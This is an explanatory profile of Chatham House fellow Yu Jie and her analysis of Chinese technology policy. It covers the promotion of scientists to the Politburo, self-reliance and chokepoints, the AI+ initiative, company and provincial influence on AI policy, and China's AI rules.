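# Yu Jie of Chatham House on China's technology policy and AI governance ambitions

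## Who is Yu Jie, and what has she said about technology and AI?

Yu Jie is a Senior Research Fellow on China in the Asia-Pacific Programme at Chatham House, a policy institute in London. She is not the exiled Chinese writer of the same name. She studies how politics inside the Chinese Communist Party shapes China's economic and foreign policy, and she has taken the same approach to technology. She has written about why Beijing wants to make advanced chips and aircraft engines at home, which officials it promotes to get this done, and what the spread of AI may do to jobs. She has published much less on AI governance, meaning the rules that states and international bodies set for AI.

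### Career and method

Before moving into policy research, Yu worked in the London office of Roland Berger, a management consultancy, from 2009 to 2011, according to her Chatham House biography. She specialised in Chinese state-owned companies' investments in Europe and in strategies for European multinationals entering the Chinese market. From 2011 to 2018 she headed China Foresight at LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign-policy think tank, where she is still an associate fellow. She has given evidence on China's foreign affairs to several UK parliamentary committees. She also leads a project on China studies under Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, with funding from the European Commission and UK Research and Innovation.

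She also advises FTSE 100 companies and large financial institutions on China's economy and geopolitics, which readers may want to consider when weighing her views. This work keeps her familiar with the questions investors ask and ties her to clients with money at stake in China. Her biography does not name these clients.

Technology is not Yu Jie's declared field. Chatham House says she focuses on how China's domestic political economy and its foreign policy affect each other. The China-Britain Business Council lists her focus as economic diplomacy, and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also lists how Beijing makes foreign-policy decisions.

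Her explanations of Beijing's foreign and science policy reflect that background. She asks what the leadership needs at home and what it can afford. At a Chatham House panel in early 2026 on China's vision of world order, the chair, Ben Bland, asked her whether there was any money behind China's new global initiatives. She replied that the best funded, the Global Development Initiative, has roughly a tenth of the resources of the Belt and Road Initiative, the older programme of Chinese-financed infrastructure abroad. She said Beijing was spending less because it had found that money does not reliably buy political support, so it now tries to win the argument first.

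She also draws on the lives of leaders. On the same panel she traced Xi Jinping's attachment to self-reliance to his teens, when he lived in a cave in the far west of China. She contrasted him with Deng Xiaoping, who went to France as a young man, and with Jiang Zemin, who started out as a technician in a Shanghai ice cream factory and had to work with Westerners there. This is the weakest part of her method, because the party sent millions of young people from the cities to the countryside in those years, and they surely did not all come to favour the same economic policy. The appointments and plan documents she mostly relies on in her writing are stronger evidence, because anyone can check them.

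### How the party sets technology policy

In China, the party makes decisions and the state carries them out. A Party Congress renews the party's leadership every five years; the 20th met in October 2022 and the 21st is due in October 2027. The Congress elects a Central Committee, which has 205 full members and 171 alternates according to Chatham House's *China's leaders' meeting confirms Xi's authority* (2025). The Central Committee elects the Politburo, whose 2022 intake was 24 senior leaders, including the seven members of its top body, the Standing Committee.

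In practice, the senior leadership picks the Politburo, as Yu (2023) explains in *China's new scientists*, and it looks for loyalty, competence and grassroots experience. Several members run a province or major city at the same time. Chen Jining, for instance, an environmental engineer with a doctorate from Imperial College London, became party secretary of Shanghai in 2022. Ambitious provincial officials therefore aim for a Politburo seat, and Yu uses this to help explain why the provinces have taken up AI so eagerly.

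The party has also gained more direct authority over the ministries. In March 2023 the National People's Congress, China's parliament, endorsed a new Central Science and Technology Commission, which sits directly under the Politburo and has authority over the Ministry of Science and Technology.

The Five-Year Plan turns the leadership's priorities into a programme for the state. China has used such plans since 1953, as Harris (2026) notes in *Plenums and plans in China*. The 15th, for 2026 to 2030, rests on detailed guidelines that the Central Committee agreed in October 2025 at a plenum, one of its periodic full meetings. Yu (2025), in *China’s Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction*, put the guidelines at 16,000 words in 61 sections, "a formidable task even for native Chinese speakers". The National People's Congress approved the plan in March 2026.

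The 15th plan is long but not always detailed. Harris finds it sturdy in some respects and "frail, even non-existent, in others", and Yu complains that the framework offers little on where new jobs will come from. The Politburo of 2022 oversaw the drafting of the plan, but the leaders who emerge from the 2027 Congress will have to carry out most of it.

Self-reliance, the plan's central phrase, is Beijing's aim of making critical technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut off the supply. A chokepoint is a technology or component that China must import from a few foreign suppliers, whose governments could block its sale. In 2018 the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* identified around 35 chokepoints in a series of articles. In 2023 Yu thought the most acute were high-end components such as advanced semiconductors, along with aircraft engines and specialised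 steel alloys.

American export controls exploit this kind of weakness by restricting the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China can retaliate using its near-monopoly over critical minerals, which Yu counts among its sources of clout in trade negotiations.

The AI+ initiative is China's policy of using AI across the whole economy. Beijing launched it in 2025, according to Shiv Nadar University's *China pushes for technological self-reliance amid economic pressure and geopolitical tensions*, and gave it a prominent place in the 15th Five-Year Plan. Chatham House's *China’s Five Year Plan commits to economic resilience* (2026) lists manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and urbanisation among its targets, and reports a proposal to raise digital industries to 12.5 per cent of GDP. Yu adds "social governance", the state's management of society, to the areas the initiative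 covers. The emphasis throughout is on using AI widely, which is a different goal from building the world's most powerful model.

### Her record on technology

The closest precursors to Yu's technology work are two 2022 articles on party politics. One was a guide to the upcoming Party Congress for *The World Today*, Chatham House's magazine. The other, for *Nikkei Asia*, was about how Xi was preparing the party for "new realities".

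*China's new scientists* followed in July 2023 and is still her most substantial work on the subject. It starts from the fact that five of the 11 newcomers to the Politburo in 2022 were prominent scientists. Yu reads their promotion as a sign that Xi has put self-reliance ahead of fast growth, and she doubts that science will thrive as the party tightens its control. She worked from published speeches, policy documents and secondary sources. This makes the paper easy to check, but she infers the leadership's intentions largely from whom it promotes and what it says in public.

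AI is a small part of the paper. Yu names it, along with quantum computing and semiconductors, as a sector in which Beijing wants to be self-reliant, and she discusses the party's wish for a digital economy that meets its own standards of governance. But the five people whose careers the paper focuses on rose through space, nuclear power, environmental engineering and the arms industry, not computing.

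AI became more central to Yu's work in late 2025, with the new plan. On 24 October she and her colleague James Kynge discussed the plan and AI's place in it on Chatham House's weekly podcast, *Independent Thinking* (2025). In her December article in *The World Today*, Yu treats AI mainly as a labour-market problem. She writes that the AI+ initiative may create work for AI engineers, data specialists and content creators, but that it is far from clear that young Chinese have the skills for those jobs, and that people who trained for the property and service sectors may lose out. She is also unenthusiastic about the suggestion that AI could help care for the elderly, which she thinks addresses only one symptom of an ageing population.

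Two other Chatham House commentaries cover the same ground, but her authorship of them is unconfirmed. She probably wrote the one on the October 2025 plenum, which shares whole phrases with her December article. The other, a March 2026 comment on the finished plan, also discusses at length graduates who cannot find suitable work.

Her fullest remarks on AI are spoken. In April 2026 she joined Kynge and the economist David Lubin on a panel about China's economic model; the transcript is Chatham House's *Same engine, new fuel*. Bland, again in the chair, asked her whether Chinese business or culture made people readier to try AI tools. She thought acceptance of new technology was higher in China and traced this to the 1950s, saying that physics and chemistry had since been the subjects that could get a graduate a job anywhere. She also credited official propaganda, which presents AI as a source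 of convenience and efficiency. As an example, she said her mother, a 70-year-old pensioner, had tried to explain to her how OpenClaw works. OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. She offered no survey evidence to support the anecdote.

By Yu's count, four of the plan's 18 chapters deal with algorithms, AI and the digital economy, and another passage calls for changes to what schools and universities teach. She inferred from this that policymakers may already expect AI to destroy jobs on a large scale.

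On that panel, she described a mismatch in the labour market. The office jobs that young people want came from the property and internet booms and are now disappearing, while factories, especially in the south, cannot find enough highly skilled workers. She suggested that families reduce the hardship, because many parents of today's young adults draw generous pensions and would rather support an only child at home than see that child work in a factory. If she is right, youth unemployment could stay high for some time before it led to open discontent, although her argument does not apply to families without such pensions.

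At the same event, she spoke briefly about companies' influence on policy, the career motives of provincial officials, and export controls as a spur to China's own chip industry. Kynge, rather than Yu, made the most sweeping claims of the evening, saying that AI might give China an entirely new economic engine and calling the American controls a complete failure.

Yu also told the audience that her paper on how China decides which innovations to fund was "soon to be published". No published version had been found by early December 2026. The paper would presumably set out the evidence for her claim that companies help to make policy, which she supported on the panel with only one example, from the robotics industry.

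Yu has said even less about regulating AI. The closest she came in April was to observe that people in China talk less about privacy, and about how much data the government can collect on individuals, than about the benefits of AI. Bland asked Kynge, rather than Yu, whether AI might loosen the party's control and whether Beijing had safeguards or could shut the technology down. Kynge also took an audience question about Chinese equivalents of a powerful model that the American company Anthropic had held back, and whether the state might step in.

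Searches found no work by Yu devoted to China's rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), the international AI safety summits, or the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the international body that China proposed in 2025. She comments often in the international press, but the searches also found no signed articles by her on technology in the *Financial Times*, at the BBC or at Project Syndicate. Such work may exist.

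Her colleague Kynge wrote what Chatham House has published on these newer subjects. In *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, Kynge (2026) wrote about China's bid to set the rules for AI as its models catch up with American ones. A month later, he wrote about the market for humanoid robots in *Is China’s humanoid robot industry a bubble?* (2026). Yu and Kynge are both senior research fellows on China in the same programme and often share a stage, so it is easy to credit one with the other's opinions.

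## Why does Beijing want technological self-reliance, and can the party deliver it?

In *China's new scientists*, published in July 2023, Yu doubted that the party could achieve self-reliance while tightening its control over science. Chinese technology has since advanced further than her forecast suggested, and party investigations have brought down two of the five scientists she profiled.

### From economic planners to scientists

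The five are Chen Jining, an environmental engineer who took charge of Shanghai; Li Ganjie, a nuclear scientist who once headed the nuclear safety regulator; Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun, who helped run the Chang'e 3 lunar mission; and Zhang Guoqing, a former chief executive of the arms maker China North Industries Group.

Yu pays as much attention to the kind of official they replaced. From the 1982 Party Congress onwards, the leadership often chose Politburo members for their experience in economic planning. The 2017 Politburo had three members with a strong background in planning, while the 2022 Politburo had one, He Lifeng. The drop fits Yu's view that resilience to foreign shocks had replaced fast growth as the priority.

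Yu argues that scientists had never before held so many posts at such a high level, though she acknowledges that engineers have run China before. Jiang Zemin trained in electrical engineering and his successor, Hu Jintao, in hydroengineering. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States deported in 1955, led China's missile programme and later groomed both Yuan and Ma.

A fall from three planners to one is a small change in a body of about two dozen people, but the larger Central Committee changed in the same direction. Wei (2026), in *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top*, reports that the committee had 15 members from China's elite science and engineering academies in 2012 and 30 in 2022. The 30 made up about 8 per cent of the committee, though only seven were full members.

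Zhang is only loosely a scientist. According to Yu's own profile of him, he took a first degree in electrical engineering and then became a manager in the arms industry, starting with projects in the Middle East. Three of the five had been senior executives of state-owned companies, and Yu treats that experience as a second reason for their promotion. Xi may have wanted people who had delivered large state projects at least as much as he wanted scientists.

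She also thinks the choice strengthened Xi personally. Officials who rise through local government tend to pick up allies and interests there, which can turn into what she calls "dukedom economies". Aerospace engineers have had little contact with local officials for most of their careers. All five had also worked with Xi and owed their rise to him, so Yu expected them to side with the centre against the provinces.

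This part of Yu's argument depends on the claim that their time in provincial government was "relatively brief". But by her own account, Yuan and Zhang had held provincial posts since 2013 and Ma since 2015, which is long enough to acquire local interests.

### The fear of being cut off

Yu traces the policy to China's split with the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev. Senior party members know that Moscow then cut off technology China needed for both civilian and military purposes. Beijing was already seeking to become a self-reliant leader in ten strategic sectors through Made in China 2025, an industrial programme launched in 2015, when American restrictions made the fear of being cut off more urgent.

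The 2018 newspaper series made that fear more specific by identifying 35 chokepoints. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) lists several of them, including photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, heavy-duty gas turbines, and software for designing aircraft. The suppliers were overwhelmingly in the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States, and Yu says very few Chinese companies could design and make their own versions.

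Cheung, who directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, adds a figure missing from Yu's paper. When Chinese media organisations reviewed the list in 2023, they found that only 14 chokepoints remained. If they were right, China had closed 60 per cent of the gaps in five years. However, Chinese media have an incentive to report success, and a count gives a type of stainless steel the same weight as a lithography machine.

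Chinese firms also had commercial reasons to keep importing. Yu notes that Chinese universities often make discoveries but rarely turn them into products, and that companies doubt the quality of domestic components and prefer foreign suppliers they trust. More money for laboratories alone would not fix this, because domestic substitutes also need customers.

Self-reliance is hardest to achieve in chips. Yu puts Taiwan's share of world semiconductor production at about 60 per cent, so a war over the island could deprive China of components its industry needs. She says China's leaders have to weigh secure supplies against their goal of "reunification". Success in making chips at home would therefore seem to remove one of Beijing's reasons for restraint, though Yu does not draw that conclusion.

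### "Infrastructure" and "space"

Yu judges whether the policy can work by looking at the "infrastructure" and "space" that scientific progress requires. By infrastructure she means money and physical institutions, and by space she means academic freedom, room for critical and creative thinking, and frequent exchange with scientists abroad. She thinks China has built the infrastructure very quickly while losing the space.

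Yu Jie has plenty of evidence on infrastructure. Chinese universities awarded about 1.4 million bachelor's degrees in engineering in 2020, roughly seven times the American number. A natural scientist returning from overseas could expect a standard salary of around $150,000, and eligible start-ups could get $300,000 to $600,000 in seed funding. Provinces added housing and help with school fees. When Li Ganjie was party secretary of Shandong, he told officials to set numerical targets for attracting talent, especially in AI and biochemistry, and their promotions partly depended on meeting those targets.

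Two of her statistics need care. She says spending on basic research, which seeks knowledge without an immediate use, has grown rapidly as a share of GDP. Her chart shows spending on all research and development, including the work of turning existing knowledge into products, so it doesn't show whether basic research grew. Her table of OECD data on the movement of scientific authors shows China going from a net loss of 336 in 2015 to a net gain of 3,109 in 2021. The table gives these figures in thousands, but they presumably count individual authors, since otherwise China would have gained more than three million scientists in a year.

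On space, Yu describes several kinds of damage. Party officials intervene in research programmes far more than they did in the 1990s and early 2000s. Small technology companies worry about unpredictable policy. Young engineers increasingly want the lifelong security of government jobs. Foreign partners have become warier of working with Chinese institutions. Yu also quotes a 2014 speech in which Chen, then president of Tsinghua University, warned against producing "high-performing robots without individual character and creative thinking".

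From this she concluded that China would "struggle to achieve Xi's ambitious targets", though elsewhere in the paper she called the long-term effect of party control uncertain. She also predicted that funds for science would "most certainly fall short" because China would need the money to recover from the pandemic.

The distinction is useful because a government can order more spending, whereas more space would require the party to give up some control. But Yu measures only the spending. She gives no figures for how far academic freedom had shrunk or how many discoveries were lost as a result. Her migration table also fits poorly with the argument, because it shows more scientists moving to China than leaving during years when she says conditions there were getting worse.

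Yu argues that the United States helped to drive these scientists out. The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, led to very few arrests but frightened many researchers of Chinese origin. Her explanation is plausible, and it means that China's appeal depends on how much freedom it offers compared with the alternatives, so it could become less free and still gain scientists if its rivals become less welcoming.

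### How the forecast has fared

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College and an associate fellow at Chatham House, challenges Yu's view most directly. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, Lind (2025) discusses the "king's dilemma", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's term for a ruler's choice between keeping tight control, which stifles innovation, and loosening it at the risk of being overthrown. Lind argues that China's leaders escaped this dilemma through "smart authoritarianism", a mixture of firm political control and selective economic openness.

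In Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), Yu Jie described how the party invested in education, let scientists and businesspeople travel, and tolerated a large private sector under its supervision. Its censors often slow access to information or bury it under other material instead of banning it outright, so researchers get much of the knowledge they need while political opponents find it hard to organise.

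Lind can point to China's entry into the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of economies, in 2025, ahead of France, Germany and Japan. Chinese companies lead the world in electric vehicles and commercial drones. In AI, she says, China rivals the United States in publications and patents, and companies around the world are adopting Chinese models because they perform well and cost far less to run. But in 2026 Kynge still described Chinese models as catching up with American ones.

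DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and openly available models drew worldwide attention, complicates Yu's argument. Lind points out that most of its engineers trained in China, whereas Yu based much of her argument on leaders who had learned abroad. Yu wrote that all five scientists had spent a substantial time studying or working in advanced economies, although her profiles record this only for Chen, Li and Yuan. Still, engineers trained in China may owe something indirectly to exchange with other countries. Chen earned his doctorate in London before he ran Tsinghua, where later students benefited from what he had learned.

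Lind and Yu disagree mainly about how much openness China still has. Lind accepts that an economy needs some openness to innovate and thinks the party allows enough, while Yu thinks Xi has been taking it away. Lind argues that tightening comes in phases, and cites the easing of pressure on technology companies since 2023. This is a reasonable reading of that episode, but a theory that allows for both tightening and loosening is hard to prove wrong. Patents and rankings also reflect investments and foreign contacts from years earlier, so they may not yet show the effects of Xi's tighter control.

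Cheung offers a different reason to doubt Yu, which is that central control may help for some purposes. From the mid-1950s, China developed nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites under direct party leadership. The scientists in these programmes had to innovate because they could not get foreign technology. Cheung thinks Xi is reviving that model on a far larger scale, with about two dozen consortia in which state-owned companies lead universities and private firms towards chosen goals. He also sees the new Central Science and Technology Commission as a return to the party-run system of the Cold War.

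The precedent has limits. By Cheung's own account, Mao's weapons scientists produced original designs, but China built few of the weapons. The missile programme also drew on foreign learning, since Qian had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model seems best suited to a few well-defined projects where the state is the only customer, but a commercial chip industry has to make millions of reliable parts at prices companies will pay.

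Some research also supports Yu's pessimism, partly for other reasons. *Persistent Problems in China's Innovation System* (2026), a chapter in an academic handbook, acknowledges the growth in patents, publications and industrial clusters but concludes that politics and institutions still prevent an efficient system. Local officials face the wrong incentives, banks favour state-owned and well-connected companies, and programmes duplicate one another. The chapter also criticises how industrial policy balances exports against government purchasing. Like Yu, it counts growing centralisation under Xi as part of the problem, but the four main constraints it identifies concern administration and finance more than academic freedom.

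These findings are compatible with Lind's. A country can reach the forefront of several technologies while wasting a lot of money, particularly if it is as large as China and its leaders care more about security than about returns. The waste may matter more as growth slows and the state has less to spend.

Chinese officials now sound much more confident than they did when Yu was writing. In March 2026 Han Wenxiu, who runs the daily work of the party's top economic policy body, said that China's capacity to innovate had "passed a critical inflection point" and that this made it hard for outsiders to derail the country's development. Trivium China's *Han Wenxiu signals shift in perception of China-US tech competition* (2026) contrasts his remarks with Xi's warnings in 2023. Also in March 2026, the science minister claimed new breakthroughs in core chip technologies but gave no details.

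Such statements are weak evidence of technical progress, because Beijing gains if Washington believes that US restrictions are futile. The leadership has not declared self-reliance achieved, and in July 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang was still urging the country's top scientists to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

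Yu's forecast has held up poorly on innovation, above all in AI. It could still prove right about self-reliance, because a country can build excellent AI models and still need foreign equipment to make the best chips. She gave no date by which the damage should appear, and Xi's deadline for turning China into a leading scientific power is 2035.

### What became of the five

Yu expected some of the five to become candidates for the future leadership. By early December 2026, one of them could no longer become a candidate and another was very unlikely to.

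Ma fell first. The authorities announced in April 2026 that they were investigating him, and in July the party expelled him and sent his case to prosecutors on suspicion of bribery. According to Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026), investigators found that he had taken huge sums and sought favours for others in business, project contracts and promotions. These are the party's own findings, but they describe the kind of entanglement Yu thought an outsider would avoid.

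Chen followed on 24 November, when Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) reported suspected severe violations of discipline and law but gave no details. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, called the news a surprise and said he had no idea what was behind it. Chen was the fourth member of the 2022 Politburo to fall, after Ma and the generals Zhang Youxia and He Weidong (ABC News, *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining*, 2026). Both civilians, Ma and Chen, came from Yu's group of five.

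With so few cases, this could be chance, but it suggests that promotion by Xi gave the scientists little lasting protection. Analysts see his anti-corruption campaign as a way to enforce loyalty as well as punish graft, according to the Associated Press' *China expels Politburo member Ma Xingrui in Xi’s anti-corruption campaign* (2026). The weak local networks that made these men useful to Xi may also have left them with fewer allies when they came under suspicion.

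The other three are still in office. Li has moved from the party's personnel department to its United Front Work Department, which handles relations with people and groups outside the party. He held that post when he briefed non-party figures on 2 November, according to 新华网's *李干杰受中共中央委托向党外人士通报中共二十届五中全会精神* (2026). Yuan was still party secretary of Chongqing on 30 November, according to 凤凰网's *袁家军在两江新区调研持之以恒推进全面从严治党工作并接待群众来访* (2026).

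On 7 December the party appointed Zhang to Chen's old job in Shanghai, in addition to his existing duties (Xinhua, *CPC Central Committee appoints Zhang Guoqing*, 2026). Holders of the Shanghai post, including Premier Li Qiang, have often risen to the top leadership. Zhang now looks the best placed of the group for promotion in 2027, although he has the thinnest scientific record in Yu's profiles.

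None of the five appears to be the leading voice on science policy. In 2023 Yu listed technology as part of Zhang's portfolio and said it was unclear who would head the new Central Science and Technology Commission. Ding, who sits on the Standing Committee and so outranks Zhang, instructed the scientific academies in a speech in July 2026. That makes him a plausible head of the commission, but Xinhua's report of the speech does not give him that title.

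## Who shapes AI policy inside China?

In April 2026 Yu argued that outsiders overestimate how far the Chinese state directs AI and innovation. At the panel on China's economic model, a doctoral student asked about the long-term effects of Chinese AI companies relying more on state money than Western ones do. According to Chatham House's transcript, Yu replied that the "conventional wisdom" that central government leads the process misses much of what happens, and that companies had become a "de facto decision-maker".

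### How companies gain influence

According to Yu, many of these fields are new to officials, who therefore depend on the companies that work in them. Leading companies ask the government for extra money, and officials tend to give it to those they already recognise. Once a company has grown large enough, the government invites it to help make policy. Yu called this a bottom-up approach, though she also described it as an interaction between companies and the state.

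Her only example was a robotics company in Hangzhou that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had visited. She said its chair now sat on the board that makes policy for humanoid robots. The company is Unitree Robotics. *Merz's visit highlights new opportunities* (Mo and Chen, 2026) reports that Unitree's founder and chairman, Wang Xingxing, showed Merz round on 26 February 2026.

Wang does hold an official post, but it is narrower than Yu suggested. In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a committee to write standards for humanoid robots and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls a physical body. Wang is one of its five deputy chairmen, according to the *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. SESEC's *MIIT Establishes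 New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* describes the committee's work, which covers components, complete robots, applications, safety and ethics. The work does not include deciding who gets public money.

Standards still matter commercially because a safety or performance test can favour the designs of the companies that helped write it, and China has more than 140 makers of humanoid robots (China Daily, 2026). More than half of the committee's 76 members come from companies, all Chinese-owned, including Huawei, Baidu and Xiaomi. But the ministry's chief engineer chairs the committee, and two of the deputy chairmen come from state-owned innovation centres.

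The timing fits Yu's sequence. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree's revenue rose from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.7 billion in 2025. Wang joined the committee at the end of 2025.

The evidence on funding is thinner. Hangzhou's government has given its AI start-ups, including Unitree, money and other incentives, according to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Caixin's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree’s IPO Prospectus Reveals Heavyweight Tech Backers* (2026) also lists state funds among Unitree's backers. Neither source shows that Unitree asked for support first, or that officials chose it because they knew its name. The company also earned about 44 per cent of its main revenue abroad in 2025, so it had other sources of growth.

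A better example of company influence is the regulation of generative AI in 2023. That April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed requiring developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published amendments, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The final version, in July, adopted many of the suggestions, according to the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 history of Chinese AI policy. The companies had help from academics, whom Yu left out of her answer. The timing also helped, because ChatGPT and a weak economy had made Beijing anxious to catch up.

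### What the state keeps for itself

Other researchers give the party a larger role. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) find that industrial policy has become more centralised under Xi. The science commission created in 2023 is one of several party bodies that have gained power over ministries since 2018. Beijing prefers state-owned companies in capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries. It leaves faster-moving fields, including AI, to private companies, which it steers through incentives, official designations and political oversight.

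Companies can shape the details of AI policy because they know more than officials about robots and AI models. But the party chooses the priority sectors, and companies have good reason to present their plans as serving those priorities. So even when companies initiate a funding request, Beijing has already determined what is worth requesting.

Officials also choose whom to support in more formal ways than Yu's remark about familiar names suggests. By late 2024 the industry ministry had designated about 14,600 specialised smaller companies as "Little Giants", which get help with credit, investment, taxes and public contracts. DiPippo and colleagues also find that tax deductions now dominate state support for research and development, while direct government funding has stayed flat. A company can claim a deduction without knowing anyone in government, so Yu's account probably fits grants and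 state investment funds better.

State spending varies by technology. MERICS finds that chips get the most support, with the three phases of a national investment fund amounting to 139 billion, 204 billion and 340 billion yuan. Developers of models and applications get much less direct help, most notably local government vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 per cent of a start-up's computing costs.

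Neither chips nor AI models clearly confirm or contradict Yu's account. The state spends heavily on chips, but Huawei, a private company, also has great influence over the effort. It coordinates much of the work, invests alongside a state fund in Shenzhen and has access to up to 70 per cent of the capacity of SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. DeepSeek, by contrast, became important with limited state support, so its rise owes little to the cycle of requests and funding that Yu described.

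ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* adds that the state has recently prioritized funding early-stage AI companies, some of which are presumably too new to be well known. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in two years, so most companies in the field never take part in a policy committee.

### Provincial leaders and the 2027 Party Congress

Later in the panel, a data scientist asked how China's decentralised economy affects the spread of AI. Kynge said that companies were adopting AI to keep up with their competitors, and that use of Chinese AI models had risen by 40 per cent in three months. Yu added that the adoption of AI was also "a political campaign". She said provincial party secretaries and governors who want a Politburo seat in October 2027 need achievements to point to, such as economic growth and investment in technology, so joining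 the AI drive was "essential as a political mission".

Good evidence supports this. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the surge of local AI projects partly to political incentives, citing Liaoning, a north-eastern province that aims to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. A similar rush followed the national AI plan of 2017 and continued well after that year's Party Congress. An approaching Congress may strengthen the incentive, but provincial leaders seem to respond to Beijing's priorities whether or not one is near.

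DiPippo and colleagues report that economic growth is still the biggest factor in officials' promotions, despite Xi's attempts to add broader measures of performance. So an AI project is useful to an official if it quickly raises investment or output, whether or not anyone needs it. This may help explain why, according to MERICS, up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources have gone unused.

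At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi complained that officials launching projects kept mentioning AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing them. The new Five-Year Plan is also meant to curb duplicate local subsidies. An ambitious provincial secretary who copies other provinces' AI projects therefore runs some risk of displeasing Xi, whose approval matters most. Yu did not mention this risk.

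Her two claims are compatible if they describe different decisions. Beijing makes AI a priority, provincial leaders compete to show results, and companies supply the knowledge and the projects. A provincial leader who needs results has a reason to fund a promising local company and promote it in Beijing, which helps the company gain influence there.

Yu had described part of this arrangement in 2023. The central government issues broad guidance on the digital economy, provinces adapt it and often test it in pilot projects, and Beijing may then extend the results across the country. She credited Yuan Jiajun, when he was party secretary of Zhejiang, with encouraging small technology companies and getting several to work with Zhejiang University on data for exporters. Unitree is based in Hangzhou, Zhejiang's capital, so it developed in one of the provinces where this approach was strongest.

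Yu's description of companies as the "de facto decision-maker" does not fit easily with the explanation that provincial leaders spend on AI to impress their superiors. When leaders do this, companies benefit from a decision that the party has already made. Yu gave the two explanations in answer to different questions and did not say which matters more.

### How the party restrains companies

The platform crackdown showed how quickly a large company can lose its influence. In late 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the internet company Alibaba, after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. They later fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan for demanding exclusivity, the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion for coercive contracts, and the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion for breaking data laws. DiPippo and colleagues accept that some of these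 cases addressed real market problems, but say they also reduced private companies' independence.

In April 2026, Kynge brought up the crackdown and wondered whether disruption from AI might provoke a similar reaction, but he said there was no evidence of this and that Beijing's attitude was still to "let it rip". Yu only helped date the Ant episode and explain what the company was, and she seems to have published no separate analysis of the crackdown.

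By Yu's logic, growth earns a company a place in policy discussions, but it can also bring closer supervision. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, China's leaders invited prominent AI entrepreneurs to high-level party meetings. Authorities in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based, reportedly began screening its potential investors, and some of its employees reportedly had to hand in their passports, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The party also has less visible means of control. It had units inside half of private companies by 2018, and the state holds small stakes with special rights in some of them.

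Yu discusses control most fully in her 2023 paper, where she argues that a digital economy "cannot exist in a political vacuum". She pointed to two changes that March: a new National Data Bureau inside the state planning agency, and the transfer of the internet regulator to the party's direct control. In her view, China had "yet to find a workable balance" between the economic benefits of digital technology and control over it. She expected Xi's emphasis on ideology to blur the line between commercial opportunity and national security, citing the demand that generative AI embody "socialist values".

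For this example, Yu relied on press coverage of the regulator's April draft, so she did not consider how companies and scholars got it softened. That episode would have strengthened the argument she made three years later.

The rules themselves are context here, since Yu has not analysed them in detail. The main national ones, as the Carnegie Endowment describes them, deal largely with what the public sees:

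| Subject | Date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Providers must be open about their algorithms, give users control over personalisation and promote "positive energy" |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 | Providers must label AI-generated content and register users under their real names |
| Generative AI services | July 2023 | Providers file their services with the regulator; technical standards published later set out security requirements |
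| Labelling of AI-generated content | Adopted March 2025, for use from September 2025 | Providers must add visible labels and hidden markers in the file |

As of mid-2025, Beijing had put off a comprehensive AI law and preferred to add rules one at a time. Regulators may have added more rules since. Companies have continued to launch products under this system, filing 238 generative AI services with the regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

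The Carnegie Endowment also sees a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels behind in technology and tightens it when it feels strong. If so, companies had unusual bargaining power in 2023, and the success of Chinese models since then may have weakened it. But the slow economy strengthens the companies' position, because Beijing still needs them for growth.

### Public enthusiasm, privacy and jobs

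Ordinary people have no part in Yu's account of how companies and officials make policy. She described public enthusiasm for AI and a muted debate on privacy, but both are hard to interpret. Official propaganda promotes the technology, and campaigning against state surveillance would be risky, so people may have worries that they keep to themselves.

The state has given users some protection, mainly against companies. The 2022 rules led platforms to let people turn off algorithmic recommendations. A planned digital ID system would limit the personal information companies can see, but the government would collect more of it.

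Kynge came back from his latest trip more struck by public anxiety. He said many people in China were worried about AI, and he thought a backlash and a shortage of jobs for 18- to 24-year-olds could come as early as August 2026. Yu also said young people feared they would not find the graduate jobs they wanted, but she put more weight on the end of the property and internet booms.

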